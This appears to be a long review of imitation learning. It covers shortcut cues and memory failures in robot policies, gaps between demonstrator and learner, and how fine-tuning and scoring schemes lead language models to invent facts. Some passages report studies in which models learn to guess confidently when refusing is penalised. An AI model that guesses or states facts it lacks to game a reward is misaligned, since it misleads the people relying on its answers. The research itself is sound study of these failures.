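*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies on tasks like this with a real two-armed robot. The first saw only the current images, and the second also saw past images from regular intervals. The third had the same history as the second but also learned to predict the actions at those past moments. The fourth used the paper's own method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), in which a vision-language model checks once a second whether a relevant event has happened, such as a drawer opening. The only past images this policy receives are from those events.

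| Task | Current images only | Regular history | History plus predicting past actions | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Rebuilding a stack | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Regular history was worse than no history on two of the four tasks. The policy sometimes made the dropping movement over the bowl with nothing in its gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

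Sobol Mark and colleagues blame the demonstrations' poor coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators produce few of the histories that a clumsy learner will create. In a simulated task where the robot types a password, they also trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. Its count became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on its own runs the accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The extra training had apparently taught it a way of counting that worked only on demonstrations.

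### Whether memory guides the choice

A robot can succeed at a memory task without using its memory reliably. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested individual decisions by a policy called Mem-0. In one simulated task, the robot picks up a block and later has to return it to the tray it came from. The researchers created pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but everything the policy could currently see was identical. They then ran the policy with each memory, using the same random numbers, and recorded where it began to move the block.

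Mem-0 had completed all 20 ordinary episodes of this task. In the 64 pairs, changing the memory always changed the movement, but the movement favoured the correct tray only 73% of the time. The policy chose correctly for both histories with all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. If its errors had been spread evenly, there would have been only about 10 such pairs ($0.73^6 \times 64$), so the errors must have been concentrated in certain cases. The policy was right 11.5% of the time for one tray position and at least 86% of the time for each of the other three. Such errors may go unnoticed in ordinary episodes because the robot has time to correct its course.

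In a second task, where the robot had to exchange two blocks, the memory changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose. The memory had some influence over longer periods. When the researchers replaced Mem-0's memory partway through the block-returning task with one from an episode with a different target, the robot went for that target in all 48 trials. On a real robot, a retrained version completed only 9 of 32 attempts to return an object, and 5 of those 9 ended at the wrong target.

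### A memory used as a clock

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, November 2026) identified elapsed time as one wrong cue. The simulated robot has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times, from one to five, and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 time-stamped frames spread evenly over the episode. When the robot was made to stand still twice for five seconds, its successes fell from 47 of 50 episodes to 16. On a task that involved carrying the cube back and forth, they fell from 44 to 10. Nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early. On the first task, the robot with the pauses failed all 34 episodes that required more than one placement.

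The pauses themselves did no harm. When Zhang and An repeated them but kept the frames out of the memory, the number of successes returned to within three of the original. Altering only the time stamps also caused failures. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, the robot succeeded 18 times and pressed the button early in all the remaining episodes. When the clock ran at half speed, it made extra placements.

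The policy learned this from the demonstrations, which proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed placements in 89% of cases. The demonstrations also contain almost no pauses, so training almost never penalises a policy for treating elapsed time as progress.

Retraining the policy without time stamps did not solve the problem. Pauses still reduced successes to 21 of 50, because the frames recorded during a pause took up space in the memory. Adding pauses to the training data made the policy worse at counting. Zhang and An got better results by changing what the memory stored. If the scene returned to an earlier state without the robot having touched or released anything, they reduced that stretch to a single frame. This at least doubled successes under pauses, but they detected these stretches using information from the simulator that a real robot would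 have to get from its sensors.

### Wrong causes or too little data

Researchers disagree about whether these failures are about causes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the failures are a form of distribution shift. They point out that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could see everything that influenced the demonstrator. With unlimited demonstrations of every situation and a flexible enough network, behaviour cloning would learn the right response to every combination of cues. In the brake-light example, it would learn to brake for a pedestrian while the light is still off, as drivers do at the start of every stop. A real learner has limited data or a limited network, so some errors remain. They are concentrated at moments of decision, and each wrong action affects the learner's next input.

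Spencer and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning with 25 demonstrations came close to the demonstrator on most of seven standard control tasks. They also used better optimisation and different networks to repeat earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and report reasonable results. They accept that more data would not help if something hidden from the learner influenced the demonstrator, a case that *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats as a separate problem.

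The robot experiments give this view partial support. On Sobol Mark and colleagues' mug task, the policy with regular history at first got worse with more demonstrations but eventually matched BPP. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on a simple task in which the learner sees its goal once and must remember it. Success with a full history fell as the task got longer, and the benefit of more demonstrations appeared to level off. The kind of data also matters, because more demonstrations at the same steady pace would leave elapsed time just as good a predictor of progress as before.

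Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, argued in November 2026 that more data cannot remove some shortcuts, because they solve the imitation problem exactly. They studied a small network that corrects a larger, fixed policy. When the fixed policy proposes action $b$ and an operator takes over with action $h$, the small network learns to output the difference, $h - b$. Suppose it sees both the observation $o$ and the proposed action $b$, and outputs a correction $\Delta(b, o)$. Its error is

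$$\Delta(b, o) - (h - b) = \left[b + \Delta(b, o)\right] - h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that copies the operator directly. Because the small network receives $b$ as input, it can cancel $b$ and substitute any action. Learning a correction is therefore the same problem as learning the whole task from the operator's few interventions, however much data there is.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the fixed policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received $b$ as input lowered success to 40%, while adding one without that input raised it to 95%. On a real robot plugging in connectors, two hours of human corrections raised success from 10% to 53.3% when the network did not receive $b$. Retraining the main policy with HG-DAgger on the same amount of human correction gave a success rate of 20%. Each of the real-robot figures comes from only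 30 attempts.

Guo and colleagues' proof is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' work. With unlimited corrections, a network that learned to copy the operator exactly would perform well in the situations those corrections covered. The shortcut does harm because a small network has to learn an entire task from a few examples. The proof also depends on $b$ being part of the quantity the network has to predict, which isn't true of a brake light or a clock. But someone correcting a robot on site will never have unlimited data, and removing one input is much quicker than collecting more data.

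### Testing for a wrong cue

Before running a policy, a developer can use held-out demonstrations to check it for copycat behaviour. The developer measures accuracy separately on the steps where the demonstrator's action changes, or changes most if the actions are continuous. A policy that is 95% accurate overall but nearly always wrong on those steps is probably repeating the previous action.

To test a suspect input, the developer can train a second policy on the same demonstrations with that input masked, then run both. If the masked policy predicts the demonstrator's actions less accurately but performs better when run, the input was misleading. If it does worse on both measures, the policy probably needed the input. Masking the input only in the finished policy is quicker, but the result is harder to interpret, because a network never trained on images with the dashboard masked may fail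 just because the image is unfamiliar.

For a policy with memory, the developer can insert a pause that changes nothing about the task, then repeat the test with the pause hidden from the memory. If only the visible pause causes failures, the fault is in how the policy uses its memory. Speeding up or slowing down the time stamps shows whether the policy relies on elapsed time. Zhang and An found that two runs under the same conditions could differ by 8 successes out of 50, so these comparisons need many episodes.

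Researchers can test a single decision by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same. For the car, they could edit the brake light in a recorded image and check whether the predicted braking changes. For a robot with memory, they can present the same scene with two different pasts and check whether the robot makes the right choice for each, since a change in movement alone proves little. The random seed must also stay the same, because in the real-robot tests by Zhang and colleagues, a new seed altered the commanded joint positions almost nine times as much as a different memory did.

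## When the demonstrator knows or can do more than the learner

A policy that ignores every misleading cue can still do much worse than its demonstrator if it lacks an ability or information the demonstrator had. More demonstrations often don't help, because they show what someone with that advantage would do, and the learner has to act without it.

### When failing is the closest match

*Against mimicry*, an essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. The person would prefer slow successes, but by several natural measures a robot that always fails resembles the person most.

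One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's:

$$D(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person}) = \sum_x P_{\text{robot}}(x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{robot}}(x)}{P_{\text{person}}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a quick success, a slow success or a failure. If the robot always fails, the divergence is $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The person never stacks slowly, so if the robot ever does, the sum includes a division by zero and the divergence is infinite. The table also gives the chance that the robot and the person have the same outcome in independent attempts, and how often a judge who sees a single attempt could correctly say which of them made it.

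| Robot's behaviour | Success rate | Same outcome as the person | Divergence from robot to person | Judge's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 5% | 3.0 nats | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 95% | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | infinite | 100% |

A robot that always fails is as hard to detect as one that matches the person's success rate, if detection is measured by the judge's accuracy. Always failing becomes the hardest behaviour to detect if the judge has to give a probability instead of a verdict and the judge's error is measured by log loss.

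Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the person to the robot, which weights each outcome by how often the person produces it. Quick successes make up 95% of the demonstrations and the robot never produces one, so the divergence is infinite for every policy the robot can carry out and can't be used to rank them. If the model assigns a fixed probability of 0.1% to quick successes, the loss is finite, but it is lowest when the remaining 99.9% goes to failure, because the demonstrations contain some failures and no slow successes.

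In practice, behaviour cloning usually trains a network to predict movements rather than their outcomes. The network may predict the person's quick movements accurately, but when the robot attempts them, the result depends on how its arm responds to commands it can't keep up with. The training doesn't teach the robot to fail, but it doesn't lead it to the slow method either.

In a discussion of his own proposal, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen replied to Christiano that a good sequence predictor minimises the divergence from the person to the copy. He expects it to learn everything a person does that it "can" learn. Too few examples or a poor approximation could produce failures like the one with the blocks. This is a good answer if more training would overcome the robot's limits, but in Christiano's example it wouldn't. Minimising this divergence doesn't teach a predictor that can't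 do what the person does to do the next best thing.

The simplest remedy is to have the person steer the robot. The recordings then contain slow successes, because the arm can't produce quick ones. Christiano also suggests letting the person use other AI tools while demonstrating, much as Sha and colleagues' assistant helped operators thread a nut. Neither remedy works if the network itself is the limit, for instance because it can't remember enough. Christiano's more general answer is to score the result rather than how closely the robot matches the demonstration, either by inferring the person's goal or by having someone rate the robot's attempts.

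### Copying a decision without its reason

Suppose a doctor checks each patient's chart and prescribes penicillin to the 90% who aren't allergic to it and another antibiotic to the 10% who are. The recordings contain the conversation and the prescription, but not the chart. If $u$ stands for what the chart says, the policy with the lowest log loss is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_u P(u \mid o)\,\pi^\star(a \mid o, u)$$

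Leo Gao points out in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that sampling from this policy amounts to guessing $u$ and then acting as confidently as if it had been observed. If nothing in the conversation reveals the allergy, the copy prescribes penicillin to a random 90% of patients. This matches the doctor's proportions, but only 82% of patients get the right drug ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), and 90% of the allergic ones get penicillin. Always choosing the more probable drug, penicillin, would raise the share of patients who get the right drug to 90%, but every allergic patient would get penicillin.

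The copy could ask about allergies, but it doesn't, because the doctor already knew them and never asked. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the general problem that a demonstrator who already has the information never shows how to look for it. The failure is easy to miss because the copy prescribes as confidently as the doctor did.

The recordings lack the right cue, unlike in causal confusion, so even unlimited data wouldn't help. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the demonstrator hears car horns but the recordings are purely visual. The demonstrator's expected reward is 1, while any policy based on the learner's view earns 0.5. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) proves a bound on the lost reward that includes a term $2\delta H^2$,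 which remains even when the learner's prediction error is zero. Here $\delta$ reflects how much of the demonstrator's private information the learner can't work out from the history, and it is zero if the history contains all of that information.

A hidden input therefore doesn't always matter. If allergic patients always mention their allergy, the copy doesn't need the chart. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether the recordings and a person's diagram of what influences what are enough to guarantee successful imitation.

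The same problem can arise even when the learner sees everything the demonstrator sees. Gao's example is a demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses the calculator provided. A copy that is worse at arithmetic will use it just as rarely and get more sums wrong. A copy that knows more than its demonstrator will look up things it doesn't need and still make the demonstrator's mistakes.

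The obvious remedy is to give the learner the chart. If that isn't possible, the doctor can record demonstrations without looking at the chart. The doctor then has to ask about allergies, and the recordings show when to ask and what to do with the answer. If neither is possible, training needs a signal from outside the demonstrations. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) combines imitation with reinforcement learning and varies the weight on each during training.

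### How demonstrations can teach a model to invent facts

People who write example answers for a language model know facts the model hasn't learned. Suppose the question is where a little-known novelist was born, and the writer answers "Trieste". A model that already associates the novelist with Trieste learns to answer from what it has stored. A model that has no information about the novelist can lower its loss only by memorising this answer or by learning to name a plausible city. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk, and Goldberg (2023) wrote it up in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, because nobody knows which facts the model has stored. One reader objected that, in OpenAI's published results, the model made up less after supervised fine-tuning than after the reinforcement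 learning that followed.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to guess this way by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When every training question came with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. When they used the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them regardless of familiarity, the model gave that reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

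A multiple-choice experiment showed the guessing even more clearly. In the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C, which is the blind guess that minimises log loss on the unfamiliar training examples.

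Training a model on new facts can also make it worse at answering questions it could already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set. The model learned the examples with unknown facts much more slowly than the rest, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. A version trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the test questions that the original model had answered most reliably when training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% after it had memorised the whole training set.

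*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether imitation explains this damage. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names resembling those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. If the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds should do similar harm. But with a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. They conclude that the new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. In a separate test with real facts, they added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model. The penalty cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the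 new facts.

This result doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because the two groups measured different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Kang and colleagues looked at how it responded when it had never known the answer. Interference may explain most of the first kind of error and imitation much of the second.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect on ordinary example answers. They asked a small model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each factual claim in the answers and sampled two replies to each question to find out what it already knew. They then made three training sets with the same prompts and 302 refusals, changing only which claims they kept in the other answers. The table shows how each trained model did when asked for biographies of 500 people.

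| Known claims, as a share of the factual claims kept | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in the training data can't explain the rise from 13 to 214, since it was the same in every version. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the rise happened because answers with only known claims no longer included examples of someone confidently stating facts the model lacked. But the more careful model also gave fewer correct facts. The comparison is imperfect, since the answers in the 100% version contained more claims on average.

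Even that model got nearly half its claims wrong, so unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning are only part of the problem. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models start inventing details about unfamiliar people during initial training, at the same time as they learn facts about others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also blame tests that reward guessing by scoring "I don't know" the same as a mistake.

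Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can solve the problem now looks too strong, since both Kang's and Becker's groups got models to invent less by changing the example answers. Reinforcement learning also doesn't solve the problem automatically. When Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for either a wrong answer or a refusal, the model learned to guess. With four options, a blind guess scores an average of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$, which is better than the $-3$ for refusing. When the model lost no points for refusing, it learned to refuse.

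### Treating its own actions as evidence

A copy that guesses a hidden fact may go on to treat its guess as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. This is a correct prediction about the expert. But if the model doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random, it will still predict a prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half:

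$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The error can persist even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a copy begins by giving every machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The chance that machine 3 is the best should fall to

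$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 8\%$$

But if the copy reads its own choice as if the expert had made it, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 33\%$$

The copy is now more likely to play machine 3 again, and it treats that choice as further evidence that machine 3 is the best. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, where machine 1 was the best, a copy played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, never tried machine 1 and won only five times. When they stopped copies from treating their own choices as evidence, the copies in all three sample runs were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

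Language models can make the same error because their own output becomes part of their input as they write. People who state someone's birth year in a biography have usually looked it up. A model that guesses the year may then continue as if a well-informed author were writing, and state a birthplace just as confidently. The Decoder reports that Schulman, in his talk on invented facts, listed continuing an earlier mistake as one form of the problem.

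The effect is small when the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact. When they don't, Ortega and colleagues recommend letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done. DAgger uses nearly the same procedure for a different problem. Even a learner that predicts the expert perfectly, and so has little need of DAgger, can mistake its own guesses for evidence about the hidden fact. Recordings of the expert alone can't correct this error without further assumptions about what the expert knew, because they never show what happens after a guess.

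### Whether a copy can keep learning

People also learn while they work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's capacity to keep improving for as long as it exists, and notes that most current AI systems don't have it built in. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a model can't acquire this capacity by imitating someone who has it, at least when the learning takes months or years.

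Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning. A language-model-style network is trained on a million steps of the program's progress to predict each move. Its developers then fix its weights and let it play. Byrnes expects the network to copy the play it was trained on, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the original program would. The program improves by changing its weights after each batch of experience. Because the network's weights are fixed, its temporary internal activity would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes.

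Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the learning program itself. A real network can represent far fewer possibilities. He also accepts that models can imitate a few steps of learning from the text in front of them. But he claims that, in practice, the only way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

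Critics have several replies.

- A model can write notes and reread them. Each word it produces gives it another round of computation, so no fixed limit applies to the number of steps in its reasoning. Byrnes answers that notes about a truly new subject are like a textbook. If linear algebra had been missing from its training data, the model would have to make sense of every page with the same weights that didn't understand the last one.
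- A long context might do the work of changing weights. The model stores internal results for everything it has read, and later steps can use them. Byrnes objects that the early layers of the network can't use what the later layers worked out, except through the words the model writes. The critics think a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can use.
- Reinforcement learning on very long tasks could reward models for learning as they go. Even the critics who suggest this expect it to be inefficient.
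- Developers could retrain the model regularly on its own work. Byrnes agrees that this would count as a learning process, but it changes the weights, so it isn't an example of a fixed copy that keeps learning.

Success using notes and long contexts could, in principle, show that Byrnes is wrong about imitation, but success using reinforcement learning or retraining could at most show that the limit doesn't matter much in practice. The strongest language models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their success on long tasks doesn't test his claim. Byrnes says he isn't arguing that language models can't become superintelligent.

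Some researchers have trained networks on the complete learning histories of other programs and reported that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes doubts this, because a network that has seen a program become good at a game can quickly reach the same level by copying the program's later play. One critic offered a small counterexample, in which a network imitated 50 steps of a simple slot-machine strategy and went on learning until step 100, but doubling the length of such a simple task is weak evidence about learning a profession.

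Byrnes has suggested a better test. Researchers would record a program while it learned a game, stop recording well before it reached its best play, and train a network on the recordings by imitation alone. They would then fix the network's weights and let it play for much longer. If it kept improving and found strategies absent from the recordings, as the original program does when it continues, Byrnes would be wrong about that kind of learning. For language models, researchers could remove all linear algebra from the training data, then supply textbooks and see whether the model could solve problems that the books don't cover. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, but says nobody has run the experiment. Even if it did fail, a larger model might still succeed.

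## Written demonstrations in the training of language models

When a person writes an example answer for a language model, the answer is a demonstration with the same parts as a demonstration for a robot. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) treat the prompt plus the text so far as the observation, and the next token, which is a word or part of a word, as the action. Adding the token to the text gives the next observation, and the finished response is the episode.

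Suppose the prompt asks what colour the sky is and the writer answers "The sky is blue". Training turns this into a series of examples. After the prompt, the correct action is "The". After the prompt and "The", it is "sky", and so on until a token that ends the answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_H$ are the tokens of the answer $y$, then

$$\log\frac{1}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{h-1})}$$

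The right-hand side is the behaviour cloning loss for one episode, and supervised fine-tuning minimises its average over the written answers.

### How text differs from a robot's world

A robot's next observation depends on things like friction, lighting and people walking past. A language model's environment is its own text, so its next observation is the old text plus one more token. The exceptions are models that use tools or talk with someone, because search results and replies come from outside. Developers can therefore run most unfinished models millions of times without breaking anything, but they lack a reward, as Sun and van der Schaar point out.

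A mistake still becomes part of the model's next input, and written demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. Someone who solves an equation usually deletes the false starts before handing in the solution, just as a careful driver's recordings contain few returns from the edge of the lane. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, identifies this problem in human answers, which often leave out the steps where a person checks or reconsiders the work.

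The biggest difference is that, before fine-tuning, a language model has already learned to predict text by millions of writers and can continue a prompt in the manner of many of them. A few thousand demonstrations can change which manner it adopts without teaching it to read, write or add.

### Early comparisons with human preferences

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) tested how well a model could perform after learning only from demonstrations. GPT-3 answered questions from a Reddit forum with the help of a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read the question and part of a page, then wrote a command such as search, click, scroll or quote. GPT-3 could already understand the pages but didn't know the commands, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations. Their screens showed nearly the same information as the model received. However, people could also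 remember earlier pages, while the model started each step with only a short summary.

People then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the models' answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer people preferred. Their best system drew 64 answers from the cloned model and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the plain clone's 68%.

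These two figures allow a rough comparison of the clone with its demonstrators. If the odds of winning depend only on the difference in scores, the best system scored $\log(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ above the demonstrators and $\log(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$ above the clone. The clone would then have scored about 0.51 below the demonstrators and won about 37% of comparisons with them.

More demonstrations would have closed the gap slowly. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the predicted score by about 0.13, enough to win 53% of comparisons against a model trained on half as many. At that rate, a gain of 0.75 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations, and the gains would probably shrink as the clone approached the demonstrators' level. It was easier to improve the clone by adjusting the number of passes through the data and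 the sampling temperature, which closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison on everyday requests, such as writing a story or summarising a text. About 40 contractors wrote answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. It then used reinforcement learning against the reward model to produce InstructGPT. Judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations 73% of the time.

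InstructGPT was trained on both the demonstrations and the rankings, so the result doesn't show that a ranking is worth more than a demonstration. A fair test would have spent the same money on more demonstrations. But the experiment gave clear evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each of two public collections, using about a million examples from each. These collections favoured tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas. The two models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons against the model trained on 13,000 prompts.

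### Whether human reasoning limits a model

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't outperform the human examples. To avoid this limit, DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had learned only to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct results in the required format. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor's.

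R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first fine-tuned it on thousands of worked solutions. The table shows R1's scores at each of its four stages of training, with R1-Zero's for comparison. The first two tests are mathematics competitions, the third measures how well a model follows instructions, and the fourth measures how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model.

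| Test | R1-Zero | Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Then reinforcement learning on reasoning | Then broader fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The fine-tuned model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME and 30 lower on the Chinese competition, CNMO, where R1 never caught up. These gaps don't show that human reasoning holds a model back, because R1-Zero wrote the worked solutions. People rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small number of examples. Imitating those few thousand examples still raised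 the base model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%.

Human work influenced R1-Zero too, because its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says the web pages in that training data included many answers by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without a separate set of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without imitation.

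Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested human solutions more directly. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on several sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three sets used the same mathematics questions. The first had solutions written by people, and the second had the final solutions of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The third had those final solutions plus the larger model's long reasoning, including its false starts and checks. A fourth set contained the larger model's reasoning about Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

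| Training examples | School mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Model's solutions only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Model's reasoning and solutions | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
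| Model's reasoning about Countdown | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Training on the human solutions lowered all four scores. These solutions were short and uneven, and some skipped steps, whereas the researchers had kept only model solutions with correct answers. The result is therefore evidence against using publication-style solutions to demonstrate how to solve a problem, but it doesn't show how a model would do with examples from mathematicians who wrote down everything they tried. The Countdown result suggests that such examples could be valuable, because training on reasoning about simple arithmetic nearly tripled the AIME score without teaching any advanced mathematics.

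Ren and colleagues got similar results when they used reasoning from R1 instead. Fine-tuning can thus pass on methods that another model discovered through reinforcement learning. The limit comes from the writer of the examples, which can be a person or a model.

### Applying what was learned to new tasks

Many researchers summarise the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of its tasks, a model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. Reinforcement learning, applied after some initial fine-tuning, raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In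 a navigation task, the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with further fine-tuning.

Scores that low suggest that the fine-tuned model still had the skill but was answering in the wrong terms. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles when the moves had their usual names and none when the prompt renamed them. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, the model succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions to use the new names.

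The cause is similar to causal confusion. The instructions were identical in every training example, so using them could not help a model predict the action or lower its loss. When Lin and colleagues renamed the moves at random in each training example, success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%.

However, varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, success fell from 19% to 9%. Adding written reasoning to the varied prompts raised it to 40%, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. But the reasoning came from a model that the researchers had already trained on the task by reinforcement learning, and they had discarded its wrong answers. Their reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak, since it solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles with a second model, Llama.

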